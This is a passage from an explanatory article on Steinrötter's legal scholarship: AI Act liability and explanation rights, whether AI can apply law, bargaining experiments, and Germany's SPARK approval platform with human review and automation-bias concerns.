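The 2021 draft had no rules on compensation. Ebers and colleagues accepted this because the Commission was planning separate legislation, but they wanted a clause making clear that the Act left victims' claims for damages intact. The recitals, which introduce and explain the final Act, include a statement to this effect that mentions compensation under EU product liability law.

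In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's breach of duty had caused the system's harmful output. The member states and Parliament did not agree on it, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

A new Product Liability Directive did become law. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order the manufacturer of the care robot to disclose evidence. If the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume one if the resident shows that it is likely. It also counts in her favour if the robot did not meet a safety requirement meant to prevent her kind of injury. The directive covers injury, property damage and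 loss of data but not discrimination, so the rejected job applicant has to rely on equal treatment law.

Steinrötter spoke in March 2024 on liability for autonomous driving and the EU's new approaches. In 2025 he opened an issue of the *Zeitschrift für Europäisches Privatrecht*, a journal of European private law, with the article "Der magere und diffuse privatrechtliche Gehalt der KI-VO" ("The meagre and diffuse private-law content of the AI Act").

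An open question in German law is whether people can claim damages under the Civil Code for a breach of the Act. The Code makes anyone who breaches a statute meant to protect others liable for the harm, so courts would have to decide which of the Act's duties protect individuals rather than only the public. The high-risk duties are unlikely to lead to such cases before December 2027.

The 2021 critique cited an article by Steinrötter for the point that the Act's data quality rules could help decide whether licensed data meet the terms of the contract. In 2023 he and H. Bastians published a chapter on data quality in EU law, titled "Garbage in, Garbage out". In 2024 he and J. Markert published an article in *Recht Digital* on the Act's requirements for data.

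### Explaining a decision

In 2018, before the Act existed, Steinrötter and seven other researchers, including Heinze, published work in progress that used online experiments to study how algorithmic decisions and their interpretability affect people's behaviour. The title of his 2025 article in GRUR's journal distinguishes between "explainability by design" and explaining a particular AI decision afterwards.

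The Act has a rule for each. Under Article 13, providers must design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it properly. Article 86, as quoted in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, covers decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. That person can ask the deployer what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The two rules depend on each other in practice, since an employer can hardly explain a rejection if the provider's tool gives only a score.

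AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an analysis arguing that Article 86 may have limited effect because the GDPR already has an equivalent right. However, the GDPR right mainly covers decisions a machine makes alone. Article 86 also covers decisions an employer makes after reading the machine's score, which is probably how many companies will work. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them start in December 2027, so applicants can probably make little use of it until then.

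### Later verdicts on the Act

The Act gives individuals few rights, which its recitals justify on the ground that EU and national law already provide effective remedies. There is also a practical case for regulating AI as a product, because checks before sale protect people who never learn that a system has assessed them and so never complain. This case would be more convincing if the checks were independent and the Commission had not withdrawn its liability proposal.

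Others, such as Raposo (2026) in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticise the Act for overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems. Raposo also considers the 2026 changes more cosmetic than real.

Ebers has moved some way in this direction. In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he still defended the risk-based approach he had praised in 2021, but argued that important parts of the final Act do not follow it. Among other things, he criticised the Act for not properly weighing risks against benefits. He thought careful implementation could correct much of this.

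Ruschemeier has been more concerned with what the law leaves out. She and the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff argued in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025) that EU law does too little to stop people reusing trained models for new and harmful purposes. For example, a company might screen job applicants with a model that a clinic trained to recognise depression. The AI Act would treat the screening as high-risk, but it does not generally limit a model to the purpose it was trained for.

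## Whether AI can apply the law

In his third line of work, Steinrötter asks how far AI can apply the law.

### Robots in judges' robes

Steinrötter has written about statutory interpretation since 2011, when he published an article on the rival "subjective" and "objective" schools. Broadly, the first looks for what the legislature intended and the second for what the text means today. In 2018 he published a two-page piece, "Smarte Roboter in Richterrobe?" ("Smart robots in judges' robes?"). In the subtitle, he calls this a question of principle that also concerns legal theory.

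Steinrötter was sceptical that AI could apply the law. He, Sendzikowski, Faber and Wenzel explained why in *Legal Tech* (2018), an article for students who wanted to know how much substance there was behind the hype. They found software useful for simple, frequent problems, such as checking a welfare notice or contesting a speeding fine. They also mentioned programs that had predicted decisions of the US Supreme Court and the European Court of Human Rights fairly accurately from the facts. But they argued that a program cannot make value judgements, because nobody can calculate values, and that it can at most imitate the weighing of one interest against another.

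They also objected that people who apply a statute keep questioning earlier readings of it, which improves the law, whereas human judgement enters software only once, when the programmer sets the criteria. They added that this gives the programmer great influence over the results. The four concluded that, for the time being, decisions by courts and authorities must at their core remain with people.

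Both objections apply to programs in which somebody writes every rule. In 2023, the private-law scholar Daniel Effer-Uhe described such a program, in which a legal claim branches into its requirements like a tree and the program works through the branches. He then asked where this kind of programming fails in applying the law. Nobody writes a language model's criteria this way, and its developer can retrain it when the law changes. For language models, the worry about influence concerns the people who choose the training data and write the model's instructions.

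### A bargaining experiment

Steinrötter helped plan the 2018 experiments on bargaining in which a machine advises one side. Anand, Bizer and colleagues used the ultimatum game in *Effects of Algorithmic Decision-Making and Interpretability on Human Behavior*. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money. If the other player accepts, both get their shares. Otherwise, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they find unfair. In earlier experiments, proposers therefore did best by offering 40 to 50 per cent.

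The plan had seven conditions, all with paid online workers:

1. Two people play without help. Their games provide the data for a model that predicts whether a responder will accept an offer.
2. The proposer can test any number of offers on the model before making one, and the responder knows this.
3. The system makes the offer and the proposer only watches.
4. The proposer tests offers as in condition 2 and also gets explanations of the predictions.
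5. Conditions 5 to 7 repeat conditions 2 to 4 with a new model, trained on the games from condition 2.

There were no results at that stage. Four of the eight authors carried on without Steinrötter, and Erlei, Nekdem and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Algorithmic Decision Making on Human Behavior*, reported on games with 1,178 participants. People were willing to use a system whose workings they could not see and made better decisions with it, but they gave its advice too little weight to get the best results. Some thought it unfair that a system was available at all. Explanations reduced this feeling, though the researchers warned that more transparency might also harm cooperation by changing what people regard as fair.

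### One crooked judge or a crooked system

By 2020 Steinrötter was arguing from the nature of legal decisions, telling the University of Potsdam that the legal system follows a logic of values, not formal logic. Lawyers often ask whether a decision is justifiable rather than whether it is right. For example, two judges might award 4,000 and 5,000 euros for the same broken wrist, and both awards could be justifiable.

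This is a good argument against treating a judgment as a calculation, but it does not show that a machine cannot produce an acceptable judgment. If the law accepts a range of answers, a machine has more ways to give an acceptable one.

Steinrötter had the impression that many young people would rather have a machine convict them, because they hoped it would be free of prejudice. He called this a fallacy because training data can also contain prejudices, in which case there is "a whole 'crooked' system" rather than just one or two "crooked" judges.

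He is right about the scale. A defendant who gets a harsh judge can appeal to a different one, but an appeal achieves little if the same software decides it. But software is easier to test than a judge. An auditor can submit the same file twice, changing only the defendant's name, and if the results differ, the developer can correct the fault for everyone. Bias in shared software is therefore most dangerous where nobody has the access or the duty to look for it.

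Steinrötter said he could not imagine an automated system of justice. The criminal-law scholar Luís Greco reached a similar conclusion in 2020, arguing that a robot judge, however good its software, would have judicial power without judicial responsibility.

### Legal answers from statistical patterns

In March 2024 Steinrötter gave a talk in Potsdam called "Stochastische Rechtsanwendung" ("Stochastic application of law"), which became a chapter in an open-access volume later that year. "Stochastic" refers to chance and probability. He later told the university that AI systems that learn from data rely on stochastic patterns and do not make judgements in the human sense.

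An exercise for law students shows the difference. It comes from *KI-Werkzeuge im Jurastudium* (2026), a lecture by Georg Borges, a former judge who directs the Institute of Legal Informatics at Saarland University. A DIY store wants 500 buckets of off-white paint. After long negotiations, a dealer offers them by phone, and the store confirms by fax. The dealer then emails a "confirmation" that mentions white paint, which the store's buyer misreads as off-white. The dealer delivers white paint, and the store refuses to take it or pay.

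A lawyer first establishes the facts, and she needs the law to know which ones matter. The phone call matters because it may have settled the colour. She then identifies the legal questions and finds the rules that answer them. Under German commercial custom, a merchant who does not object to a letter of confirmation may be bound by what it says. The Civil Code lets people cancel a declaration they made by mistake, but it is unclear whether this helps someone who made no declaration and stayed silent. She interprets the rule by considering its wording, place in the statute, history and purpose. Finally, she applies it to the facts and judges whether the careless reader or the dealer who changed the colour should bear the loss.

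A language model turns the exercise into numbers and calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is. It selects one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and calculates again. Its training texts contain many similar disputes, so "merchant", "confirmation" and the mention of silence make the name of the commercial custom likely to come next, and the usual arguments follow. The answer can be correct even if nobody has weighed the dealer's interests against the store's. Because legal arguments usually come with references, the same process can also produce a reference to a judgment that does not exist. When Borges asked ChatGPT about the rule on mistakes, ChatGPT described the point as disputed and set out the opinions and arguments, but its draft contained false references.

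Many current tools also search legal databases and write out intermediate steps, so their answers can follow the order of a lawyer's reasoning quite closely. This makes it less obvious why the hidden process should matter. German legal theorists have long distinguished between how a judge reaches a decision and how she justifies it. An experienced judge may sense the result first and find the reasons afterwards. Legal methodology provides standards for testing those reasons, and a court could apply the same standards to a machine's reasons.

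The best reply is that a judge is accountable for her reasons. The parties can question them, and colleagues will expect her to follow them in the next case. A model may generate a good reason that had no influence on its answer, and a different reason the next time it is asked.

Other speakers at the colloquium seem to have been more hopeful, judging by their titles. The day's programme, *Methodenlehre und Digitalisierung* (Universität Potsdam 2023), lists a talk by Marie Herberger on new opportunities for interpretation through better information. The subtitle of *KI und die triviale Maschine* (Ibold 2024) is a question about whether AI offers judges new opportunities in applying the law.

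### The opinion for the Interior Ministry

Steinrötter applied these ideas to planning and approval procedures in an opinion for the Federal Ministry of the Interior, which he described in the interview that the University of Potsdam published online in January 2026. He examined whether lawyers can use their traditional methodology for AI-based legal reviews. In the same project, Christian Czychowski dealt with copyright and IT security, and Janko Geßner with data protection.

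He concluded that they need an entirely new one. AI reaches results within the acceptable range surprisingly often, but without the steps of understanding and interpretation that the traditional methodology is meant to guide. He outlined some possible cornerstones of a new methodology:

- complete input data
- good data quality, including checks for bias
- results that people can trace or explain
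- human supervision and a human final decision

The ministry planned to combine programmed if-then rules with systems that learn from data. Steinrötter said the learning systems can handle vagueness in both the facts and the statutes. In 2018, he and his co-authors had given vague statutes as a reason for leaving decisions to people. He is now more confident in what AI can do, and his case for human decisions rests more on the constitution. Ordinary administrative law also sets a limit. Since 2017, German authorities have been able to fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the law leaves no discretion or room for judgement.

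### A wind-farm permit

Suppose a company wants to build six wind turbines near a village in Brandenburg. The authority must grant the permit if the project meets the legal requirements. Noise at the nearest houses may not exceed 45 decibels at night. The turbines also must not significantly increase the risk of death for red kites, a protected bird of prey. One pair nests 900 metres from a turbine. At that distance, federal law normally presumes a significant increase unless a habitat study disproves it or protective measures reduce the risk enough.

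The programmed rules can check whether the company has submitted the noise forecast and the bird survey, and whether the forecast stays below 45 decibels. But even when the application is complete, the file may lack relevant facts. If a farmer has written to the authority about a second nest and nobody has entered the letter, the system's assessment will leave out that nest.

Data quality also covers the case law. The distance rules for birds date from 2022, so older judgments may have used a different test. Steinrötter wants such systems to reflect the rank of a court, so that one new ruling by the highest court can outweigh many older ones by lower courts. Checks for bias matter because past decisions may contain patterns unrelated to the law. For example, the authority may have refused more turbines in villages where residents could afford a lawyer.

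The system might then propose a permit on condition that the turbine stops while farmers mow nearby, because freshly mown fields attract kites. The official needs to see which survey pages, provision and earlier cases led to this proposal. She then decides whether the condition is enough and signs the permit.

The cornerstones mostly concern what goes into the system and who supervises it, much like the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They are less helpful if the official doubts that the shutdown will protect the birds. The traditional methodology would not give her a single answer either, but it establishes which arguments count. A new methodology would also have to define how far she may rely on the proposal without repeating the analysis herself.

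### The SPARK platform

The project is very probably SPARK, a federal platform for faster planning and approval. Steinrötter said the ministry wanted a test version by the end of 2025 and would start with the hydrogen pipeline network. SPARK also started with hydrogen, and its timetable matches. It now belongs to the Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation (BMDS), which the government created in May 2025. BMDS's *SPARK* (2026), a slide deck from 31 March, mentions legal advisers but does not name him.

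Hamburg's planning system has included a SPARK prototype for hydrogen applications since 15 November 2025. A second prototype, for industrial plants, handles permits under the emissions control act, which large wind turbines also need. It was due to move fully onto North Rhine-Westphalia's platform by 1 April 2026. The federal trunk road authority was to get a third. The ministry wanted to learn from three to five uses in 2026 and expand from 2027. The ministry counts more than 300 planning and approval procedures in Germany.

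SPARK checks applications for completeness and plausibility, compares cases, and helps officials write the reasons for their decisions and use their discretion. It is meant to cut processing times by more than half without loss of quality. In March 2026 the ministry still listed proof that it actually speeds up processing among its goals for the year. The ministry promises that people will always keep control and can inspect and change every step.

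### Unusual cases

Steinrötter expects AI to make fewer errors than people in normal cases but sees a problem with atypical ones. In his view, a system may recognise that a case is unusual but cannot assess what that means, because it relies on past human decisions and lacks legal creativity. This matters in administrative law, where many provisions set out what an authority should normally do but allow it to depart from this in atypical cases. A system that treated every case as normal would remove that exception in practice.

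However, a model can learn from past cases which arguments lawyers accept and combine those arguments for facts that no court has seen. Steinrötter's own point that such systems can handle vague statutes suggests this. His claim is too strong if it means that AI can never propose a sound solution to a new problem, but it is more plausible as a warning about reliability.

There is still little evidence from German legal practice in 2026. Borges considers chatbots very suitable for examining simple legal questions. He calls finding the relevant questions the hardest task in practice, and thinks AI may be good at it because it can connect facts with legal problems. These are a teacher's observations, and they do not measure how often AI fails in unusual cases. A better test would use new judgments in which a high court departed from its earlier rulings. Researchers could give a model only the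 facts and the older law, and have experienced judges assess its answers without knowing who wrote them.

In April 2026, the presidents of Germany's higher regional courts published a paper on AI in the courts (Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte, 2026). A working group of 55 members had revised it from the 2022 version. The presidents say that AI systems must be robust, respond appropriately to new situations and maintain the quality of their results. For the basics of machine learning, they cite the handbook that Steinrötter co-edited.

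### Whether officials really check

Steinrötter expects human review to shrink to checking whether the result is acceptable. He warns that people tend to trust confidently worded AI texts uncritically. He says lawyers must not approve results without scrutiny and should be at least as competent as before. If an official misses a serious error, the state may have to pay damages.

The court presidents share this concern. They write that people lose control of a system they cannot understand, which then acts autonomously in practice. They also list automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily) and the default effect (the tendency to keep whatever option is already set) among the risks.

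Borges describes a student paper in which every citation was wrong, apparently because the student had copied them from an AI system without checking them. He advises students to verify everything an AI assistant produces. He also thinks people pay too little attention to how an existing answer influences the reader, so he recommends thinking first and then using AI for a second opinion.

SPARK works in the opposite order. BMDS wants its recommendations written like a German judgment, with the result first and the reasons second. This is convenient for a busy official, but she sees an answer before she has formed her own view. For the kites, she could instead read the survey and note her assessment before the system shows its proposal.

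People sometimes trust machines too little, as they did in the bargaining experiments by Erlei and colleagues. But those players had one small decision to make and their own money at stake. An official with thousands of pages to read and a deadline has more reason to accept a system's output.

Careful checking need not use up all the time saved. If a permit used to take 100 hours of legal work and the AI draft contains 200 references, spending ten minutes on each reference takes about 33 hours. That still fits SPARK's target of halving the time, but only if managers do not count those hours as waste. The ministry could also test the checks by occasionally adding a draft with a known error, such as a repealed distance rule, and recording how many officials notice it before the permit goes out.
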